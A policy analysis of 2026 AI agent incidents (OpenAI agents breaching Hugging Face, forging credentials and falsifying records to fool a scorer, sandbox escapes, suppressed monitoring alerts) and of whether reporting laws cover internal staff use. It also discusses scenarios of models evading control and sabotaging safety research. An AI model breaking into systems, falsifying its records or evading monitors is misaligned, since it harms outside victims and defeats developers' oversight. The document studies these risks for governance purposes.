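More cases emerged after the breach, including the three intrusions during evaluations that Anthropic reported on 30 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Meta has also disclosed incidents in which its models gained access to outside organisations' production systems. In early September Reuters connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet during training in that period, but the timing doesn't establish what the agents were doing.

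| Incident | What the model was doing | Known effect outside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic agent deletes jobs on a computing cluster | Staff use | None |
| Mythos Preview stops other users' evaluations | Staff use | None |
| Paused OpenAI model leaves its sandbox | Apparently staff use | A post on GitHub |
| OpenAI agents able to suppress monitoring alerts | Staff use | None |
| Mythos Preview breaks out and posts its method online | Evaluation | Posts on public websites |
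| OpenAI agents reach the internet in May | Training | Use of exposed Hugging Face credentials |
| Agents hijack a German website in May | Unclear, possibly training | Loss of control of a website |
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | Evaluation | Access to private data, code and credentials |
| Anthropic models enter real systems in three incidents | Evaluation | Unauthorised access |
| Meta models enter outside organisations' systems | Unclear | Unauthorised access |

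None of the incidents involving staff use has a known outside victim, which is mildly reassuring given how much staff use the models. But intrusions are most likely in hacking tests, where developers remove the filters that would block attacks and tell models to attack software.

The list is also far from complete. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI alone acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

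### Did SB 53 require OpenAI to report the breach?

Days after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that SB 53 arguably did not require a report. Three of the law's four incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the breach caused none of these. The fourth, deception, applies only under several conditions.

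**Deceptive techniques.** Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have met this condition, because they bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide their actions.

The August reports largely settle this point. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents whose transcripts they studied were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, although all those they found were small-scale tests. Falsifying a record is a deceptive technique on any ordinary reading.

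Whether the agents acted against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring is less certain, because they were trying to fool an automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent said it tampered to deceive humans, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. OpenAI also says the tampering it observed never affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately saw. But the outside investigators found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them.

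The agents believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had followed the rules, so to them it was a form of monitoring, though OpenAI could argue that a scorer only marks a test and is not a control. OpenAI also reports that agents forged administrator credentials for its internal systems. Using a forged credential is arguably a deceptive way to get past a control, whatever the agents thought about the scorer.

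KQED reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading is closer to the statute. The law exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability on assigned targets in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test naturally invites models to trick computer systems. But the instructions told the agents to use one specific weakness in one target, and nobody had asked them to deceive OpenAI or attack a real company.

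Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest condition to satisfy. Better hacking ability raises the potential damage from an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI. They argue that the breach, which caused limited financial harm and no injuries, fell far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses the law is meant to address.

OpenAI's own later statements weaken that argument. The company called the breach a "warning shot" and described it as the first known case of an automated group of agents acting offensively without authorisation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers models that evade their developer's control or carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and this breach was a smaller-scale example.

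The wording of the clause still helps OpenAI. The model must deceive its developer "in a manner that demonstrates" the increased risk, so the deception must help reveal that risk. The most alarming conduct was the break-in at Hugging Face, while the clearest deception was a series of small tests meant to improve a score. A lawyer for the state would have to connect the two, perhaps by arguing that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues' account of the agents' motives supports that argument. The case for a mandatory report is therefore stronger than it looked in July, but still uncertain.

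Arnold and Llerena also object that SB 53 makes reporting depend on whether a model was deceptive and whether an incident reveals a greater risk, which a regulator often needs a report to find out. Even if the law had applied, its short form would not have required OpenAI to explain how secure the sandbox was or whether the company had seen earlier warnings.

### How California officials read the law

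Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's homeland security division, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full reports, so Cal OES may not have known how extensively the agents had experimented with falsifying records. The agency's opinion does not bind a court, but a developer facing a similar incident can now cite it publicly as a reason not to report.

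Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to toughen the law (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach because it would have given the state several ways to act. Unlike SB 53, it would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut models down.

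Wiener does not identify which of those routes would have applied. He also had an interest in defending the bill, as its author and a candidate for Congress at the time. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues more modestly that audits and a duty to take extra precautions could have helped prevent such incidents. An audit might have found the weaknesses in OpenAI's sandboxes, but a yearly one could easily have missed a problem that developed between May and July.

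Case 3, in which a model enters another company's server during a capability test, is simpler than the real breach. California does not require the developer to report it, because breaking into someone else's server does not in itself deceive the developer, and nobody is hurt. It might become reportable if the model also falsified its records to evade the developer's monitoring. The same will be true in New York and Illinois when their laws take effect, because their conditions are essentially identical.

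The victim may have stronger reporting duties than the developer. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. In Case 3, the hacked company might therefore have to notify people, while the developer would have no duty to report under SB 53.

### Was there a duty to report in the EU?

The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, although the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August. Whether the duty covered the breach depends partly on which models OpenAI had placed on the EU market. Sol would qualify if OpenAI was selling it there. The research model had never been released, but the Commission would treat it as part of the same model as Sol if both came from the same pre-training run. The two were similar in scale, but that doesn't establish that they did. OpenAI redacted some information about the research model's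 training from the outside investigators' report.

The breach also has to count as a serious incident. It caused no death and no known disruption of critical infrastructure, but the Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's research environment, which fits that wording better than the attack on Hugging Face does. On the Commission's reading, which OpenAI could dispute, a signatory of the EU Code of Practice would have had five days to report it.

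Case 3 may therefore be reportable in the EU, if the Act covers the model and the intrusion is serious enough. A brief server intrusion that caused no damage probably would not qualify.

According to KQED, OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach. KQED's account does not name the agencies. Reports to the EU's AI Office are confidential, so OpenAI could have filed one without the public knowing.

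### What the outside investigators could examine

SB 53 had not produced a report, so the public relied on what OpenAI chose to disclose and on the outsiders it let in. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke to nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They praised OpenAI for sharing unusually extensive data and for inviting them back when they found gaps.

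OpenAI nevertheless limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, leaving out the May warnings and the later compromise of its own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, from 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. The parties also agreed that the investigators would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well the company had investigated and responded.

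The agreed scope of the outside report included the date of the 27 June alert but not the quality of OpenAI's response to it. A regulator therefore cannot learn from the report whether the on-call staff made a reasonable decision with the information they had. Mission Local quotes Calvin as saying that the investigators did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures.

The investigators could not query the research model, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they marked. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction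 decisions, but they stand by their findings.

They had so much data that they had to use Sol agents for much of the analysis, even though Sol had taken part in the attack. They noticed that the Sol agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents under review, and they could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled them. The broad account is probably sound because they checked many findings against the original records, but detailed claims about what the agents were thinking deserve more caution.

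### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a community. Xinhua's account of the suit does not mention a claim that OpenAI failed to report under SB 53.

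Bonta alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per defendant for each violation of the competition law.

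OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, citing its technical report, the independent report and stronger safeguards. Other developers have had similar incidents, but that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own.

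The deception claim depends on whether what OpenAI told the public was true, not on whether OpenAI had deployed the model or whether SB 53 made the breach reportable. The state could therefore bring a similar claim over staff use if a company misrepresented how it supervised its internal agents. But a lawsuit comes long after the event. Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September, more than two months after the breach. If the complaint is accurate, this investigation led OpenAI to acknowledge more than fifty incidents it had not disclosed publicly.

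## Why regard staff use as a test phase?

A developer with an unreleased model can fairly say that it is still finding out what the model does. On this view, staff use is the last stage of testing, and an agent that misbehaves during it has revealed a fault before release. Five arguments support the view, though few people have made them in full. At the final committee hearing on SB 53, on 11 September 2025, four trade associations opposed the bill as it then stood. According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), they did little more than state their positions and refer to a letter, and none argued aloud that staff use is testing. The case has to be pieced together from exemptions in the laws, letters about related issues, and researchers who raise the difficulties but favour regulation.

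### Finding faults before release

Tests are meant to reveal faults while they are still easy to fix. Evaluations miss some faults because real work puts a model in situations that no test designer thought of. Staff use is therefore a further test, and requiring an incident report when a developer finds a fault this way would treat a successful test as a failure.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports much of this, because the most worrying behaviours appeared only once staff used the model for work. Without those weeks of staff use, Anthropic's outside partners might have been the first to encounter them.

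Legislators have accepted parts of the argument. SB 53's deception clause exempts tests built to provoke deception, and the EU AI Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. Neither law describes ordinary staff use as testing, so that view is at most implied. The trade associations came closest to stating it in their September letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted. They objected to SB 53's whistleblower rules, writing that researchers experiment in "novel contexts where there may be significant disagreement on what actions constitute risk".

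But calling something a test does not usually end the duty to report on it. Kwon and Casper note that American drug companies must send the regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing. Trials are meant to find side effects, and companies still report the ones they find.

The argument also depends on an eventual release. The online commentary *Beware delaying public deployment* said Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for "4 months and counting", although partners had access for part of that time. In August 2026 Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. If a model never leaves the company, staff use is its only use, so any faults found then are found in service rather than in testing.

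### When a test session ships real code

Suppose an engineer asks an unreleased model to rewrite part of a payment service, then reviews the change and ships it. Customers' money now passes through the new code. The company also logs the whole session as test data, which its researchers later use to score the model. Kwon and Casper think it is normal inside a developer for the same session to be both operational use and part of development.

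If the company's label decides what counts as a test, the session was a test. But so was every other staff session, since logging takes little effort and the company wants the data anyway. The label therefore can't distinguish one kind of staff use from another.

Purpose is a more promising criterion, but the engineer and the research team had different purposes. Some legislators have decided such mixed cases against the developer. *SB 1047*, the vetoed forerunner of SB 53, would have restricted the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm for purposes "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance. The EU's exemption for scientific research likewise requires research to be the "sole purpose", so the payment session would fail both tests.

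SB 53 is more lenient when a developer shares a model with outsiders, because only the main purpose matters. That test would be hard to apply to staff use. A developer could claim, perhaps correctly, that the data from ten thousand sessions is more valuable to it than ten thousand small code changes. Pistillo adds that purpose alone doesn't clearly separate scientific research from product research, since general findings may later be used to train new models.

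The third candidate is effect, meaning whether the session changed anything outside the test. It did here, because the code is running in a live service. It would not have if the engineer had worked on a disposable copy and thrown the result away. Using effect also gives a sensible answer for the Hugging Face breach, which was a test by purpose and label but still compromised an outsider's private data.

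However, waiting for actual harm would repeat SB 53's main weakness. A better rule would depend on whether the agent could write to live systems, read real credentials or reach the internet during the session. It would cover a supposedly sealed test that leaks, as OpenAI's did in July, because of what the agents reached. The session's purpose would matter only for exempting a contained test designed to provoke the behaviour that occurred.

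Kwon and Casper suggest similar criteria, including whether the company relies on the work and whether the system has access to sensitive infrastructure. They concede that regulators could not easily verify such facts. A limit on the computing power used to run a model would be harder to game, but might not correspond to risk. They also warn that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research. Those are real drawbacks, but the rule would not constrain a developer that could avoid it by calling a session a test.

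### Few users, all employed by the developer

The people who use an internal model are few, known to the company and trained to work with it. The developer can brief them and switch the model off at short notice. A model sold to the public has customers who depend on it and anonymous users who may be trying to abuse it.

Companies do regard staff use as a test phase. Kwon and Casper describe developers accepting weaker safeguards internally because they control the environment and know the users. Google DeepMind reasons similarly about misuse by its own staff. SB 53's definition of "deploy" depends on access by third parties, which implies a similar view. Some evidence also supports this view. No known incident from ordinary staff use has had an outside victim, and OpenAI took down an internal model that its employees liked.

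The argument is based on the number of users, but an agent's reach does not depend on how many people use it. A chatbot acts mainly by answering whoever is typing, while an agent acts on whatever it can connect to, even if only one person started it. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model behind most of the July attack, and Arnold and Llerena stress that the harm came before any external deployment. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that a developer might use a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets. Only one trading desk would be using it, but other people in those markets could lose money.

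A developer can't withdraw a model promptly unless it knows something is wrong and takes it seriously. OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the alert of 27 June and let the run continue. In July, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Switching a model off also does nothing about weights that somebody has already copied.

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the evaluator METR asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and to improve monitoring against rogue use by insiders. Those precautions would be largely pointless if an employment contract were a sufficient safeguard.

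The limited reach of internal use justifies dropping duties meant to benefit customers. A developer doesn't need to publish instructions, usage restrictions or warnings for people it can speak to directly. But a regulator learns about internal use only if the developer reports it.

### A model that changes every day

Customers usually get a named version of a model with a release date, while staff may get a slightly different version every week or even every day. Nobody outside the company depends on the internal version staying the same, so engineers can keep training it on the company's own code, connect it to new tools and split it into variants for different teams. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and adjusts daily through February. The company judges each change too small to matter, yet by March the system may be substantially different.

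One could conclude from the constant change that there is no fixed product to report on, since a report filed on the fifteenth day might describe a model that nobody runs any more. Kwon and Casper instead treat constant change as a gap in regulation that legislators should close. In their July 2025 letter, reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the trade associations raised a related fear that a detailed published protocol would tie a developer to old safeguards after it had found better ones.

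This is a good objection to rules that certify a model once, on the assumption that it won't change. It is much weaker against incident reports, which describe events. If an agent disabled a log on Tuesday, that remains true after engineers replace the model on Wednesday. A developer could complete every item on California's short form for a model it has since retired.

Ball and Ramakrishnan see rapid change as a reason to attach duties to the company instead of the model. American law often treats banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug rules attach to particular drugs, whose development is slow and changes little from year to year. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced general-purpose AI research. Such a company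 would have to report regardless of which model snapshot its staff were using.

The trade associations instead asked California in their letters to focus on the risk of the model rather than the size of the developer, since a small company such as DeepSeek can also build a risky model. That is a fair point about which companies a law should cover, but tying the law more closely to the model makes the instability problem worse.

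Constant change does make incidents harder to investigate, because investigators may need the exact version involved and the developer may have overwritten it. Developers can solve this by keeping snapshots and logs long enough for an investigation.

### Finding less by looking less

The incentive argument is harder to answer. Developers discover many internal incidents by looking for them. If each discovery brings a filing, a possible penalty and a document that a lawyer may later use against the company, managers have a reason to look less closely and to discuss what they find aloud rather than in writing.

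Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a law applied only once a model had shown dangerous properties, it would create "quite perverse incentives" for developers to avoid investigating or disclosing them. This could do considerable damage, because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these models. Arnold and Llerena, who like Ball and Ramakrishnan do not oppose regulation, find the same problem in duties that depend on a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company gains by doing a poor one or none at all.

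Under SB 53, a developer that examines its internal use less closely has less to report. The law does not say what an assessment of internal-use risk must contain, so a less detailed assessment leaves the developer less to summarise for the state. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery, but the law sets no standard for the monitoring that leads to discovery. Two developers could have agents that behave identically, but one reviews every session and the other keeps few logs. The first would regularly have to decide whether something like Case 1, the disabled logging check, is reportable, while the second would have no incidents on record.

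The abandoned duty to report when a model first crosses a danger threshold would have made matters worse. The developer would have set the threshold, designed the test and chosen when to run it, and could have used any of these to delay reporting.

The same argument applies to released models, though, since a company can also avoid studying what they do for customers. It is an objection to any duty that begins when a company discovers an incident but doesn't require the company to look for one. A minimum duty to monitor would remove much of the advantage of not knowing.

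Developers also have their own reasons to look for incidents. An agent that deletes jobs or breaks a product costs them money, and Anthropic discovered its missing cluster jobs without help from its monitoring. Developers have less reason to look when an agent deceives an engineer and nothing breaks, which is the one kind of harmless event that SB 53 can make reportable. OpenAI expanded its monitoring in August 2026, when the law was already in force, but it had just had a very public breach, so the expansion is weak evidence of what a developer would do in a year without one.

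### Too many reports, too much in one place

Complaints about cost and secrecy are easy to find in the record. Besides opposing the quarterly summaries, the trade associations protested in September 2025 that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could enforce the law. In July the Chamber of Progress, another technology industry association, had argued that the bill would make developers spend time on speculative risks. It cited evasion of human control as an example of a risk too abstract to apply with any certainty.

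The worry about the volume of reports is reasonable. OpenAI's monitor reviews tens of millions of interactions with internal coding agents. If one in ten thousand of just ten million interactions were reportable, the company would have to file a thousand reports. Many would probably concern an agent that took a forbidden shortcut to finish a routine task. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that overbroad rules in general could use up governments' limited technical expertise.

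But the number of reports depends on the threshold. Anthropic counted a few dozen *significant* incidents during the weeks when staff used versions of Mythos Preview, and an agency could read that many reports. Arnold and Llerena would let developers report most events periodically and keep short deadlines for the few that need a rapid response. If a full report would hinder containing an incident, they would accept a simple notice first and the details later.

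The need for secrecy was a stronger objection while the bill still required publication. In July the trade associations compared publishing a detailed account of a developer's security to posting a bank's camera positions and guard routines online. METR, which wants developers to be more open even about unreleased models, concedes that transparency sometimes comes at the expense of security. Making the internal-use summaries confidential answered part of the objection, but it did not address the associations' fear of hackers.

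An office that keeps several rival companies' weaknesses on file would be worth attacking, but companies can report that an agent got past a control without listing the steps it took. Kwon and Casper cite precedents in banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, where regulators examine sensitive commercial information and keep it confidential.

The more awkward problem is that secrecy makes the reports less useful. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the information stays inside a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little benefit. A confidential system still has to get reports to someone who can act on them, such as a federal security agency.

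### What the arguments support

Instability, incentives and cost would also be problems for a model on sale. Developers update released models, can choose not to study them, and would rather not pay for reports about them. These arguments are relevant to how much a developer should report, how soon and to whom, but they cannot establish that staff use is not deployment.

Staff use differs from release in purpose and reach, and both differences are persuasive reasons to treat a contained evaluation as a test. They are much weaker reasons once the company relies on the model's work or an agent can access live systems, and engineers now use these models this way every day.

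Someone can accept that staff use is not deployment and still require reports on it. At the September hearing, Wiener spoke of "internally not deployed but internally used models" when explaining the confidential reports to the state. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

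## Why regard staff use as the riskiest deployment?

The opposite view is that letting its own staff use a model is the most dangerous thing a developer does with it, because the newest models then do the most sensitive work while nobody outside the company is watching. Two documents from early 2025 argued this when there was little evidence for it. Developers' disclosures in 2026 have since provided some evidence, but have also weakened parts of the argument.

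### Two arguments from 2025

In January 2025, METR argued that a powerful AI model, unlike an ordinary product, can endanger the public before anyone buys it. Crash-testing a car before selling it makes sense because most of the risk falls on the buyer. But thieves may take a model before its release, employees may misuse it, and an agent may pursue goals its developer never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR thought laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens were a better comparison, since they must take precautions long before they have a product.

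Three months later, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research described two scenarios that both begin with a company using its best model to automate AI research.

In the first, the company loses control of the model. Stix and colleagues imagine a model with the broad mission to "improve AI R&D". It cuts training costs to a third, so its developers give it harder work, more computing power and less supervision. Ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal then slow its work, so it learns to get around them, and every success reinforces the habit. Eventually it may hide copies of itself, weaken the monitoring or sabotage the safety research that could expose it. The scenario assumes the "instrumental convergence hypothesis", which holds that almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. It also requires the model to scheme, meaning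 to pursue its own goals covertly. As of April 2025, researchers had seen scheming only in controlled settings and in clumsy forms.

Automated research could also move too fast for the people supervising it. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that a year later the same performance needs a third of the training computation. If AI raised this to ninefold, the improvement that now takes a year would take six months. They call this a tripling of the rate, but the research would take half the time, not a third. That would still leave the company half as long to test each model before the next one replaced it.

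In the second scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next system and gradually use it for their own ends, in the extreme case against an elected government. The model does not have to misbehave for this to happen. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plan, but one run with AI might need very few. Outsiders might notice nothing, because progress from better software would not require conspicuous new data centres.

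None of the incidents developers disclosed in 2026 resembles the second scenario. The first has gained some support because OpenAI's internal agents proved able to suppress monitoring alerts. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents, but the incidents it cites happened during cybersecurity evaluations, not staff use.

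Both documents rely on much the same claims about staff use: staff have the most capable model, it has fewer safeguards and wider access, it helps build its successors, and outsiders cannot see any of this.

### The most capable model

Staff nearly always have a new model first, but how long they have it to themselves varies.

| Model | Earliest known date or period inside the developer | First release to outside users | Gap |
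|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished about six months before release | March 2023 | About six months |
| GPT-5 | Available to METR for testing three weeks before release | August 2025 | At least three weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use from 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | Six weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Existed by 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026, to selected organisations | At least 27 days |

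Only the Mythos Preview figure has a precise starting date for staff use. Maheshwari and colleagues note that OpenAI's staff may have had GPT-5 for longer than METR did. The dates for Astra come from two Axios articles, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), neither of which establishes when staff began using the model for work.

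The gap also depends on who counts as the public. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to partners. It did not offer a comparable model for general use until 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That was fifteen weeks after its staff first got Mythos Preview.

These gaps are mostly shorter than GPT-4's, which weakens the claim. A lead of a few weeks may not add much danger, and it ends once customers get the same model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) defines an internally deployed model by whether it does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model, so its definition doesn't depend on the gap.

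Their definition is a better guide to the risk. An agent that can alter training code is dangerous whether or not the model is on sale. The capability gap increases the risk, mainly for a model the developer keeps to itself.

Arnold and Llerena expect the gap to widen as models gain more capabilities useful for both attack and defence, and as AI speeds up its developers' research. Competition could also widen it, since a company that sells a model good at AI research helps its rivals. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap is itself dangerous, because AI may then advance faster than society can understand it and fewer people have the best systems. If so, releasing models earlier would reduce one risk of staff use, but also give criminals access sooner.

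### Fewer safeguards

Whether staff use has weaker safeguards depends on what the safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI distinguishes misuse by malicious people from unauthorised actions a model takes by itself, and says the second danger applies inside the company as well as outside.

Safeguards against malicious users are weaker inside AI companies. When a customer asks Claude Fable 5 certain questions about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes them to a less capable model, according to Axios. An employee with a "helpful-only" version gets a direct answer from the stronger model. Stix and colleagues also argue that developers have less reason to make an internal model safe, since safeguards on a product protect their reputation and sales.

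Safeguards against the model itself don't follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block staff from using the model. It also describes a period of restricted use before the model became more widely available as a coding agent. OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra too. It monitored staff use first and later based its monitoring of customers' use on that system.

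Some test results are encouraging. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misalignment about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a trap from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

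But Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. It is less likely to write down incriminating reasoning, and when testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that the testers had asked for this and that Astra breaks fewer rules overall. A week after the launch, OpenAI added a caution that the lack of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

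Internal users work with fewer safeguards against misuse, but it is doubtful that they also have fewer safeguards against misalignment, at least for Astra. OpenAI adopted these safeguards after a serious failure, and there is much less public information about companies that haven't had to explain such a failure.

### Access to code, computing power and weights

Stix and colleagues treat reading a company's code, changing it and running the result as separate permissions, but the combination of all three matters most. An agent that can only read training code might leak it. If it can also edit the code and start training runs, it can change how the next model behaves.

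Kwon and Casper describe internal AI systems that call on other AI systems, modify the code those systems depend on and launch training runs. Checking each agent separately, by filtering its requests or occasionally auditing its output, could miss a problem that arises only when several agents' changes combine.

But customers also give agents a lot of access. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces for unauthorised transactions, data loss and attempts to get around controls, all of which can happen in a customer's office. An agent at a hospital or an electricity company might do more immediate harm than one that crashes a developer's research cluster. Staff use is different because it can give agents access to the training process, the monitoring system and the weights. The developer chooses those permissions, and a company that keeps its coding agents away from the weights has removed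 much of this risk.

Theft by outsiders is a weak reason to call staff use the riskiest deployment. Maheshwari and colleagues judge that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a public one, and may be harder. METR's own argument also supports this view, because a trained model's weights are at risk for as long as the company keeps them, even if nobody uses them.

A thief may gain more from stealing an unreleased model than a released one. A released model mainly gives the thief a version without safeguards or monitoring, while an unreleased one also gives them capabilities that nobody can buy. Staff use also adds some routes for theft, since employees and their agents may have legitimate access to the systems that hold the weights.

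### Building and testing the next model

Stix and colleagues note that Google used AI to write more than a quarter of its new code in 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By January 2026, Kwon and Casper were citing his statement that AI was writing about 90% of the code at Anthropic.

These shares don't measure how much of the research AI does, because an engineer may decide what to build and check every line a model writes. When Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025, best practice was for a human engineer to review and approve such code, but they warned that AI might come to write code faster than people could check it.

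Estimates of how much AI speeds up research need similar care. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, according to Charnock and colleagues. But a researcher who writes experiments four times as fast may still have to wait for the computing power to run them, so the company's models won't necessarily improve four times as fast.

A fault can pass to the next model even without any speed-up. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, a misaligned model could poison the artificial data it writes for its successor, corrupt the training code, or tamper with the tests meant to catch the problem. A flaw introduced this way might persist through several generations, since each new model helps train the next, whereas a flaw in a finished product stays with that product.

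Developers already use models for this sort of work. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising the training of OpenAI's Astra, a first for the company.

None of the disclosed incidents from staff use involved a fault passing to a successor. Astra did better than Sol on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, even though other models played a larger role in supervising its training. Astra was also harder to monitor, and OpenAI's account doesn't establish whether model supervision contributed to either change. Developers' tests of each new model should catch some inherited faults, but a test that an older model helped write may miss the same faults that the older model misses.

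Selling a model can also spread its faults, because other companies may train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. According to Axios, Fable 5 passes some distillation requests to a weaker model. Staff use still spreads faults more directly, because the developer gives the model a role in training and trusts its work.

### Out of sight

When a released model behaves badly, customers complain, researchers investigate and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that staff use produces none of these signals. To ask useful questions, a regulator needs to know what a company is running, but often only the company can supply that information.

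Outsiders know much more than they did in 2025, thanks to Anthropic's risk reports, OpenAI's system cards and the evaluators now working inside both companies. Axios quotes a White House official saying that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay Astra. These disclosures address part of the complaint, but developers made most of them by choice and can usually decide how much to reveal.

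Public use is not fully visible either, because a business can keep its agents' mistakes to itself, just as a developer can. Secrecy does damage only by letting other problems continue for longer. Hugging Face noticed its intruders because they were in its systems, but if an internal agent weakened a safety test, no outside victim would notice. Secrecy therefore matters most when an agent sabotages the developer's own work.

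### An illustration: ten million sessions

Even very rare misconduct adds up when agents do a lot of work. Suppose, as an invented example, that an internal agent does something seriously improper in one session per million. Ten million sessions would then produce about ten such events. If the sessions were independent, the chance of no such events would be about one in 22,000.

The harm would depend on what each of the ten agents could access. If all ten were working on disposable copies of code, the company might lose an afternoon's work. If one of them could instead edit the data for the next training run, the event involving that agent could matter more than the other nine combined.

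If customers run one billion sessions with the same model, at the same rate of misconduct, they would have about 1,000 events, a hundred times as many as the staff. Staff use would then cause more total expected harm only if the average internal event were more than a hundred times as harmful as the average external one. That is conceivable if some internal agents can alter a future model that millions of people will use, but not if most of them are doing routine work such as cleaning up test scripts.

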